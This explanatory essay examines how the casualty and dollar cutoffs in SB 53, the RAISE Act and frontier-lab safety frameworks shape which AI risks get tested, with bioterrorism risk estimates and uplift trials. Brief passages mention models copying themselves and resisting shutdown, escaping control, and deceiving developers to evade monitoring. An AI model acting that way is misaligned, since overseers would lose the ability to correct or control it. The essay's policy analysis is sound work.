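# How Casualty and Dollar Thresholds Shape Which AI Risks Are Tested: Biology, Cyber and Persuasion

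## What are casualty and dollar thresholds, and how do they reach the test bench?

A casualty threshold is a cutoff stated as a number of people killed or seriously injured, and a monetary threshold is one stated as the monetary value of damage or loss. Lawmakers and AI companies use both, usually together, to define the worst harms an AI model might help cause. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (summarised in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). OpenAI's thresholds are much higher. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts something as "severe harm" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

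These figures also help developers choose what to test by defining the worst harms, since no developer can test a model for every danger before release. Twelve companies had published policies on severe AI risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates frontier models. The policies most often covered biological weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. Only two, those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, listed manipulation or persuasion.

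### Why unlike dangers need a common measure

A developer with limited time and few testers has to weigh the risk of a homemade pathogen against the risks of ransomware attacks and a covert campaign to swing an election. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that if a company states its limits for cyber attacks and biological weapons in the same unit, it can set them at the same level and spread its safety effort consistently. With a separate limit on each model capability, it may tolerate far more danger in one area than in another without noticing. They concede that a company could get the same benefit from risk estimates alone, without a threshold, if it acted on them.

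Deaths and dollars are the usual units partly because people already count them. For each plant, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The FBI's internet crime centre counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. No office keeps a similar count of people whose minds were changed, so someone first has to invent a metric. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to begin with harms that are easy to measure, such as fatalities, but warn against neglecting disinformation and societal disruption just because they are harder to measure.

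### The dangers themselves

A risk domain is a group of related dangers that a developer assesses together. In biological misuse, someone uses a model to make or spread a pathogen or toxin. Developers worry both about untrained people who could not do this without a model and about experts who want something more harmful than what occurs in nature. Company documents often group this domain under "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons).

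A cyber attack means breaking into or disabling computer systems, whether a person does it with a model's help or the model carries out most of it itself. Attacks range from mass-produced phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, to sabotage of critical infrastructure.

Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do. Much of it is harmless, so the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers and several company frameworks call the damaging kind "harmful manipulation". An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to change what a population believes or does. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework classes both influence operations and election interference as harmful manipulation.

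Power concentration is a small group gaining control that others can no longer check or reverse. It is an outcome more than a technique, and it might come about in several ways. Anterola and colleagues, for example, mention that automated AI research could make it worse. None of the twelve policies in METR's table of threat models lists it by name.

### From a definition to a test

OpenAI's framework shows how a threshold in deaths or dollars leads to a test, and biology is the easiest domain to trace through it. The framework starts by defining severe harm. OpenAI tracks a domain closely only if it meets five conditions: someone can trace a causal path to severe harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, the harm reaches the stated size, existing tools could not already cause it, and the damage is immediate or cannot be remedied. A pathogen that kills thousands meets the size condition.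 A domain whose damage nobody can express in deaths or dollars may fail it, and OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm when it removed persuasion from the framework in 2025.

Next comes a threat model, a described path from something an AI model can do to a harm in the world. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Anterola and colleagues put paths of this sort into a formula:

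expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm done by a success. If every stage must succeed, *P* is the product of the chances at each stage. For example, an amateur with a 50% chance at each of five stages succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model guarantees success at the first stage and changes nothing else, his chance doubles to about 6%. The unit of harm enters only through *h*, so the calculation cannot be done in any domain where *h* has no agreed unit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends this stepwise method so that developers do not design their tests in isolation from real harm.

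A domain can fail to qualify even when the feared harm is enormous. In 2025, OpenAI demoted "autonomous replication" (a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown) to a list of research topics because it judged that the threat models were not yet mature.

The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which it says extra safeguards are needed. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point at which a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. This comparison measures uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. The threshold doesn't include a death toll. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first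 model to meet the company's "Critical" cyber threshold, which likewise doesn't include a dollar figure. It describes Astra as able, with the right tools, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk estimates are still too unreliable to base release decisions on, so companies should use them to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds. But this means the thresholds are only loosely tied to risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to ask whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm while paying little attention to how likely that was. The figures in deaths and dollars therefore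 probably do more to determine which domains get a threshold than how high each threshold is.

Some domains have no threshold. Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deferred a cyber threshold in one version of its policy and dropped the category in the next. Anthropic still tested for cyber abilities. Without a threshold, a developer can keep testing but has no commitment to act on the results.

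Capability evaluations test what a model can do so that the developer can judge whether a threshold is near. OpenAI's biological tests measure whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of the five stages, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and whether it can use tools to order materials online. Nuclear weapons can undoubtedly kill on the required scale, but OpenAI moved nuclear risks to its research list because nuclear weapons work requires classified information and so cannot be studied fully outside a classified setting. Anterola and colleagues note that existing biological tests concentrate on the stages where information is the obstacle, while formulation and delivery, where the potential consequences are highest, have no agreed AI tests.

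The last step is allocating staff and money. OpenAI runs automated tests, which cost little to repeat, on every model its framework covers. It reserves "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, expert attempts to extract dangerous help, and assessments by outside evaluators, for cases where its internal Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Some risks get priority even at this stage. Chemical and biological weapons share a category, but OpenAI puts biological evaluations first because it expects biological weapons to do more damage. A domain without a threshold has no guaranteed share of this budget, though researchers may still study it. The arrangement may change: The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

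### What the "or" does

Both SB 53 and OpenAI join their casualty and dollar figures with "or", so either kind of harm is enough. A domain qualifies if it could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the definitions used "and", a purely financial cyber catastrophe would not qualify.

Each half of the definition therefore covers a different kind of danger. Anterola and colleagues used both halves when they tried to derive common thresholds for the industry. They measured cyber attacks in dollars and tied the result to the property-damage half of SB 53. For biology they used the casualty half, calling casualties "the natural unit". They could have converted deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to price a small reduction in the risk of death, but they preferred to avoid a conversion that critics could contest.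 Their scheme covers cyber, biology and automated AI research, but not persuasion.

Joining a casualty cutoff and a dollar cutoff with "or" still implies a conversion rate between them. California's cutoffs of 50 casualties and $1 billion treat one casualty as equal to $20 million at the margin. If OpenAI's plurals are read at their lowest, as 2,000 people and $200 billion, the rate is $100 million. Relative to its casualty figure, OpenAI's dollar figure is therefore about five times as high as California's, which puts any domain that depends on the dollar threshold at a disadvantage.

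### Unit, cutoff and counting rule

Every threshold of this kind involves three choices, which people often confuse when they argue about thresholds. The unit of harm is what is counted, such as casualties or dollars. The cutoff is the amount needed to meet the threshold. A counting rule limits which harms can be included in the total.

OpenAI's documents show that the cutoff can change while the units stay the same. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set the cutoff at hundreds of billions of dollars or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", without giving a number. The 2025 version put the number at thousands. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows the legal definitions, uses more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion. Across these documents, the cutoffs differ by a factor of at least 40 for deaths and at least 200 for dollars.

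Counting rules can matter just as much. If criminals used a model to commit 20,000 separate frauds in a year, at $100,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion. That would pass a $1 billion cutoff under a rule that adds up a year's losses, but not under a rule that requires a single incident, because each fraud would fall short by a factor of 10,000. With a $200 billion cutoff, the frauds would fail under either rule, and under a threshold based on deaths they would not count at all. Anterola and colleagues report their cyber estimates as annual totals, made up mostly of many small crimes, so they caution that a total above $1 billion does not mean that any one incident would meet the threshold in SB 53.

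Koessler and colleagues list other rules that somebody has to settle:

- **Time.** A window of 12 months suits a company's business year, but it would miss a weapon that takes several years to build.
- **Place.** American nuclear regulators look at people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society. For an online service used around the world, the boundary may have to be the whole globe.
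- **Causation.** A rule that admits only direct effects would include harm by malicious users and leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI.
- **Baseline.** Where a danger existed before AI, they would usually count only what AI adds, and count it in absolute terms: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

One simple hypothesis is that dollar thresholds favour cyber, casualty thresholds favour biology, and neither captures persuasion. It could be wrong because the harms overlap. Epidemics cause financial losses as well as deaths, so biology may meet both kinds of threshold. A cyber attack on a hospital can kill patients. A disinformation campaign can lead to a deadly riot, although those deaths count only if the causation rule allows them to be attributed to the campaign. Even if the hypothesis describes the thresholds correctly, it may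 not explain which risks are tested. A domain can also go untested because it lacks a workable test or a credible threat model, and changing the unit would not by itself provide either.

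## What do current laws and company frameworks count as catastrophic harm?

Three American states now define an AI catastrophe in nearly the same words. California came first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the Act's cutoff for either casualties or property damage in a single incident. The Act sets no figure for how likely the harm must be, so developers have to judge when a risk is "material".

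Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition Wiley quotes has both of California's cutoffs and the same single-incident rule. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also describes it as consistent with them. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

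Companies differ much more. OpenAI's figures are far above the states', while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) give none. The EU's Code of Practice has no cutoff either. It names four risks instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

| Law or framework | People | Money | Other conditions |
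|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Single incident; listed conduct by the model; lost equity value does not count |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended, 2026) | Same as California | Same as California | Single incident; a separate section on loss of equity |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Single incident |
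| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No single-incident rule |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Single incident; the figures are examples within a wider definition |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No figure | No figure | Plain meaning of "catastrophic"; COVID-19 as the yardstick for novel weapons |
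| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No figure | No figure | Harm at "severe scale", with no definition of "severe" |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Four named risks, including harmful manipulation |

OpenAI appears twice because it uses one definition for its own purposes and another for regulators. It says the older *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI explains that it set a high threshold in that framework so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with many smaller harms through other safety work.

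### Definitions without a number

Google's framework sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at the point where a model without safeguards could add expected harm "at severe scale". The thresholds for CBRN, cyber and manipulation all use this phrase. The glossary explains many of the framework's terms but gives no figure for "severe". In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe", again without a figure to separate the two. The lower tier covers CBRN, automated AI research and misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend), but not yet cyber or manipulation.

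Unlike a death count, this wording can easily cover manipulation. Google has an exploratory threshold for a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and it can apply without anyone converting the result into deaths. Because the test is *expected* harm, with no single-incident rule, many small harms could in principle add up to meet it. However, if Google decided that a manipulation campaign would fall short of "severe", outsiders would have no figure to check that judgement against.

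Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the worst harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition. For novel chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. This benchmark covers deaths, illness and economic disruption together, so nobody has to weigh them against each other. But it leaves some cases unclear, such as a pathogen that shuts down economies as thoroughly as COVID-19 did while killing far fewer people.

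Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic harm without numbers, but none of its four capability thresholds concerns persuasion, even though a collapse of public trust in elections might well destabilise global systems. The thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy comes a little closer to covering power concentration. Anthropic justifies the research threshold partly by the danger of rapid disruptions to the global balance of power, although that phrase suggests rivalry between states more than a small group seizing control within one.

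### Naming a risk instead of sizing it

Developers who sign the EU's Code must always treat four risks as systemic: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute notes that they must also develop risk scenarios for each one. A signatory therefore cannot exclude manipulation for causing too few deaths or too little property damage. Power concentration is not among the four, however, so it would have to be identified through the Code's separate process for finding further risks.

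OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines casualty and dollar figures from California with four risk categories from Europe. OpenAI presents the figures as examples of severe harm, so manipulation, one of the four categories, can qualify without meeting them. The framework includes manipulation because Europe names it as a risk, but it does not commit OpenAI to testing for it before release. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories. It describes its approach to manipulation as being at an early stage and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

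Anthropic wrote a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53. It describes the framework as covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Manipulation is absent from that description, as one would expect of a document written for a California law.

### When many losses make one incident

SB 53 counts only harm "arising from a single incident" but does not define "incident". The rule suits biological risks because, if someone releases a pathogen once, every infection over the following year arises from that release, however far the disease spreads.

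Whether damage from cyber attacks counts as one incident or many depends largely on the method. If a self-spreading program wipes the computers of 5,000 companies, that is probably one incident, because all the damage goes back to one release. A gang that caused the same losses by breaking into those companies one at a time would probably have caused 5,000 incidents.

Influence operations fit these definitions worst because they work by repetition. A campaign may consist of thousands of posts over several months, and no single post does measurable damage.

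OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't require losses to come from a single incident, so the losses the gang caused could be added together, though the total would have to reach a far higher cutoff. The framework also requires damage to be immediate or impossible to remedy, which makes harms that build up slowly less likely to count.

### Which losses count

The Act defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so stolen data or money taken from a bank account can plausibly count alongside a wrecked power station. Lost output is harder to include. If a cyber attack closes a port for two weeks, cargo that rots on the quay is lost property, but lost wages and sales may not be. OpenAI's term, "economic damage", covers all of these.

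This difference matters most for biology and cyber. Most of an epidemic's cost is lost work and medical care rather than property damage, so under SB 53 it has to qualify through casualties, which is only a small obstacle when the cutoff is 50. A cyber attack that shuts down businesses without destroying anything can't qualify unless it also hurts people.

Under a separate clause, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. If a breach costs a company $300 million in repairs and stolen funds and its market value falls by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts, so the breach falls well short of the threshold. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), addresses this subject in its own section, headed "Loss of equity".

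Share prices can reasonably be left out. They often recover, and they fall partly because investors expect repair costs, so counting both the fall and the repairs would count some of the loss twice. But the exclusion greatly affects persuasion, because a forged announcement that frightens investors is one of the few ways deception alone could cause a loss of more than $1 billion in an afternoon. The equity clause excludes that loss even though it would come from a single incident and could be measured in dollars, with every trade recorded by the stock exchange.

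Counting serious injuries alongside deaths makes the casualty cutoff much easier to reach when an attack injures more people than it kills. A chemical release that killed five people and put 60 in intensive care would pass California's cutoff. If only deaths counted, it would have to kill about ten times as many people to pass. An attack on a hospital's computers might also injure many more people than it killed. Shortened versions of the definition tend to leave out the injuries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions only fatalities, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, summarised the cutoff as "more than 50 deaths".

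SB 53 does not define "serious injury". Elsewhere the Act uses the narrower phrase "bodily injury", so a lawyer could argue that the casualty cutoff also includes serious psychological harm. Under that reading, victims of manipulation could count toward the cutoff, although the Act's other conditions would still be obstacles to covering manipulation.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control over a model qualifies if it causes any death or "bodily injury", even one broken arm. If a model escaped control and destroyed $900 million of data without hurting anyone, the incident would not qualify under that heading. It might qualify under another, for example if the model had deceived its developer to evade monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

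### The conduct that SB 53 requires

Meeting a cutoff is not enough. Under AGORA's text of the Act, the harm must also arise from an incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
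- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions require less of the model in a biological attack than in a cyberattack. A biological attack can count even if a terrorist plans and directs every step, as long as the model gave expert-level help, while a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who uses a model to write malicious code, but chooses the target and launches the attack himself, therefore appears to fall outside the definition however much damage he does.

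The Act does not say what makes oversight "meaningful", so the boundary is unclear. Someone who gives a model a target and leaves it to work for a week has arguably provided no oversight. If he reads its progress reports each evening and corrects its mistakes, he probably has supervised it, and the same damage might not count.

One exclusion in the Act makes biological risks in particular harder to count. The Act excludes risks from information that anyone could already find, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion covers a model that only repeats a published laboratory method. It is less clear whether it covers a model that gathers steps from 40 papers and explains why a particular experiment keeps failing, since each fact may be public even though the advice as a whole is not.

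Persuasion falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because a changed belief is neither a casualty nor a loss of property, and because influencing people is not on the Act's list of conduct. Measuring the harm of persuasion in deaths or dollars would therefore not be enough to bring it under the Act. For example, if a disinformation campaign ended in a riot with 60 deaths, it would pass the casualty cutoff, and a court might even accept that the model materially contributed. But spreading false stories is not listed conduct, so the deaths would not make the campaign a catastrophic risk unless the model had escaped control or a court treated the incitement itself as murder or assault.

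Fraud is the main exception, because SB 53's list of crimes includes extortion and "theft by false pretense", both of which work by changing what a victim believes or fears. If a model acting alone tricked a bank into transferring more than $1 billion, the theft could qualify. The law does not cover manipulation that changes how people vote.

Power concentration does not by itself meet the Act's definition, for the same two reasons. Losing control over a government is neither an injury nor a loss of property, and taking power is not conduct the Act lists. The Act also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so an administration that used AI to entrench itself by lawful means would fall outside the definition even if people died as a result.

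### How the wording moved the boundary

In July 2025, two months before SB 53 passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a broader version of the bill. That version required twice as many casualties but was looser in almost every other respect.

| Element | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
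| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding lost equity value |
| Counting rule | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyber attacks | The model can "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | The model carries out the attack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
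| CBRN weapons | Expert-level assistance | Expert-level assistance |

A hypothetical case shows how much these changes matter. Suppose a ransomware gang uses a model to help it break into 300 companies over six months, costing each company $4 million, or $1.2 billion in total. Under the July draft this would probably count, because the model assisted in cyber attacks and the gang followed one scheme. Under the enacted text it fails on two grounds, because people directed the attacks and no single break-in cost close to $1 billion. If the model had run the whole campaign by itself, the campaign would meet the conduct requirement but would probably still fail the single-incident rule.

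By contrast, the enacted text would count a case in which a terrorist uses expert-level help from a model to make a toxin that kills or seriously injures 60 people. The July draft would not have counted it, because its threshold was 100. The exclusion for publicly available information is the only change that makes biological harm harder to count. The other revisions made biological harm easier to count and cyber harm harder, while the dollar figure stayed the same.

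The change from "scheme, or course of conduct" to "single incident" also largely excluded mass fraud. Under the July wording, a prosecutor could have counted thousands of small thefts by deception as one "course of conduct", even with some human involvement. That was the closest the bill came to covering large-scale persuasion.

Dropping "rights in money" probably mattered less than it might seem, because intangible property can include money in an account. The equity clause is more clearly restrictive, because it rules out an argument that a shareholder could have made before the enacted text, that a collapse in the value of her shares damaged her rights in property.

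In its later analysis, written for a September hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the equity exclusion and the narrower definitions among changes that answered opponents' concerns. Those opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies. The committee does not argue that human-directed cyber attacks or mass frauds do less harm than the cases that stayed in. The definition of catastrophic harm therefore seems to reflect negotiation at least as much as any estimate of danger.

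A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets its threshold at 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in property", which is close to California's July wording.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to set thresholds for deciding whether a frontier model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their assessments when they release one. The Act lets developers choose their tests, but its definition of catastrophic risk sets the minimum they must consider. In biology, they must consider how much a model could help a person cause such harm. In cyber, a developer could comply while concentrating on what the model can do alone and paying little attention to how much it helps a human hacker. The law would not ordinarily require developers to assess persuasion that falls short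 of theft or extortion.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which models and companies the Act covers. The Act does not require the department to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

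## Why does biological misuse fit a death count so well?

A contagious disease keeps killing without further action by the person who released it. Each infected person can infect several more, so deaths multiply until immunity or public health measures slow the spread. An attacker therefore needs to succeed only once. Governments already record deaths, and even when doctors never diagnose the disease, statisticians can estimate its toll by comparing the number of deaths in a year with the number expected.

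Attacks with non-contagious agents have no such multiplier. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research group GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates that it would take more than ten such attacks a year, each killing more than 100 people, to cause 1,000 deaths a year. He thinks this unlikely, partly because societies would strengthen their defences after the first few. A single attack could still kill far more people. In 1993, the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that one very large release of a non-contagious agent over Washington would kill between 130,000 and 3 million, but Righetti thinks a lone individual could not carry out an attack on that scale.

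### Rare events and the average

To compare dangers by expected deaths, an analyst multiplies the chance of each event by the number of people it would kill. The middle row below is Righetti's example, and the chances in the other two rows are invented for illustration.

| Event | Chance in a year | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Epidemic | 0.5% | 300,000 | 1,500 |
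| Very large pandemic | 0.01% | 100 million | 10,000 |

The small attack is a thousand times as likely as the very large pandemic but adds only 1/20,000 as much to expected deaths. The total also depends heavily on the chance of the very large pandemic, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the true chance is ten times higher, expected deaths rise from about 11,500 a year to about 101,500. If it is ten times lower, they fall to about 2,500.

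Natural epidemics follow this pattern. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected death estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. They conclude that the distribution has an extremely "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an event falls so slowly with its size that rare extremes determine the average. The average of past epidemics is therefore a poor guide, because the next record-breaking one could change it completely. When they capped the possible toll at the world's population and extrapolated from the largest events, their estimate of the mean rose to 7 million.

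Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a thinner tail, could explain the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 350,000 people equally well. A few enormous events still account for most of the expected deaths under the log-normal, so the disagreement matters less for AI thresholds than it might seem. Even with deaths capped at the world's population, Corral's fitted values imply a mean above 10 million and a median of roughly 70,000.

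How much weight to give the deadliest epidemics is a matter of judgement. Righetti compared several published distributions and found that most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he left out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

### COVID-19 in both units

Righetti cites a World Health Organization estimate that COVID-19 killed about 15 million people, and he puts excess deaths over three years at about 20 million. Officials recorded only 2.5 million deaths in the first 72 weeks. The differences between these figures don't matter when applying a casualty threshold, because even the lowest is 50,000 times California's cutoff of 50.

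No single estimate of the economic cost is as authoritative, because lost output, medical care, government support and missed schooling overlap. The cost still ran to trillions of dollars, far above OpenAI's cutoff for economic damage, though most of it was not the property damage that California's law counts.

Analysts can also convert deaths into dollars. Righetti uses a US government value of about $8.75 million per statistical life. At that value, 20 million deaths come to $175 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Applying an American value to every country is questionable, but a much lower one would still give an enormous sum. A pandemic therefore scores highly in dollars even if the analyst leaves out the economic disruption it causes.

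### What deliberate attacks have done

Biological attacks by terrorists, by contrast, killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a review that Righetti cites. That is about one death every five and a half years.

Five of those nine people died in 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores to targets in the eastern United States. At least 22 people fell ill, and the clean-up cost about $320 million, according to *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide in the Decontamination*. The clean-up took more than three years, according to a later review, *Anthrax revisited*.

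The harm from the letters falls below both of California's current cutoffs. Even if all 22 victims count as killed or seriously injured, they are less than half the number required, and the clean-up cost about a third of the required $1 billion in property damage. Medical care, the criminal investigation and disruption to the mail may have brought the total cost above $1 billion, but the clean-up figures do not establish that, and much of the extra cost would not be property damage.

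An earlier attack hurt far more people without killing anyone. In 1984 leading members of the Rajneeshee commune contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon. They hoped to keep enough voters at home for their own candidates to win the county elections. The poisoning made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital.

This attack would score zero under a rule that counts only deaths. Under California's rule, the result depends on what "serious injury" means. The 45 hospital cases fall just short of the cutoff, but the 751 illnesses would easily pass it if six weeks of poisoning at ten restaurants counted as a single incident. Neither a death count nor an injury count would include the attempt to take over a county government.

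Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more money and scientific training than most terrorist groups, also tried to use biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, those attempts killed nobody. Its deadly 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon. Aum's failures suggest that biological weapons are hard to make work, though Righetti lists the cult among those that might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible then.

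### Estimating what AI adds

Righetti's model covers one threat, an individual or very small group who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He estimates how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, and how many of those would avoid being stopped. He then estimates how many would try in a given year, how often a release would kill at least 10,000 people, and how many would die if it did.

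He estimates that, without new help from AI, such an epidemic has a 0.15% chance of happening each year and would kill about 2.5 million people on average. Multiplying the two gives 3,750 expected deaths a year. His headline figure is 2,000 because he reports the median of many simulations, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. Even 2,000 is about 11,000 times the yearly average in the historical record.

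He then supposes that an AI model raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1%, and expected deaths rise to 14,000. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The scenario clearly meets the definition's threshold for deaths, but $100 billion is not quite the "hundreds of billions" in its dollar threshold.

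Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed his work and gave similar estimates, with medians of 2,000 expected deaths without the new AI abilities and 8,000 with them. They had read his draft first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters without showing them his numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

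Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

The survey's cutoff gives only a minimum death toll. A 0.3% chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance means at least 1,500. If such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, as in Righetti's model, the figures become 7,500 and 37,500. The assumed size of the epidemic changes the result by a factor of 25, compared with a factor of 5 for the change in AI ability.

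Scoring well on a written test is also different from helping a beginner at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured that help directly in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together modelled making a virus. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

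Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. A modest uplift from those models is therefore quite plausible, but a very large one isn't.

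The newest model in the trial became available four days before the trial ended, and developers have released far more capable ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether an attacker could obtain these or avoid detection.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues used the trial to study how laboratory evidence changes estimates of catastrophic risk. They asked 77 forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The two cutoffs are equivalent if a death is valued at $10 million, which is close to Righetti's figure, so neither is much harder to reach than the other.

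The forecasters had expected 27% of the group with AI to succeed, about five times the true figure. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, their median would rise to 0.7%.

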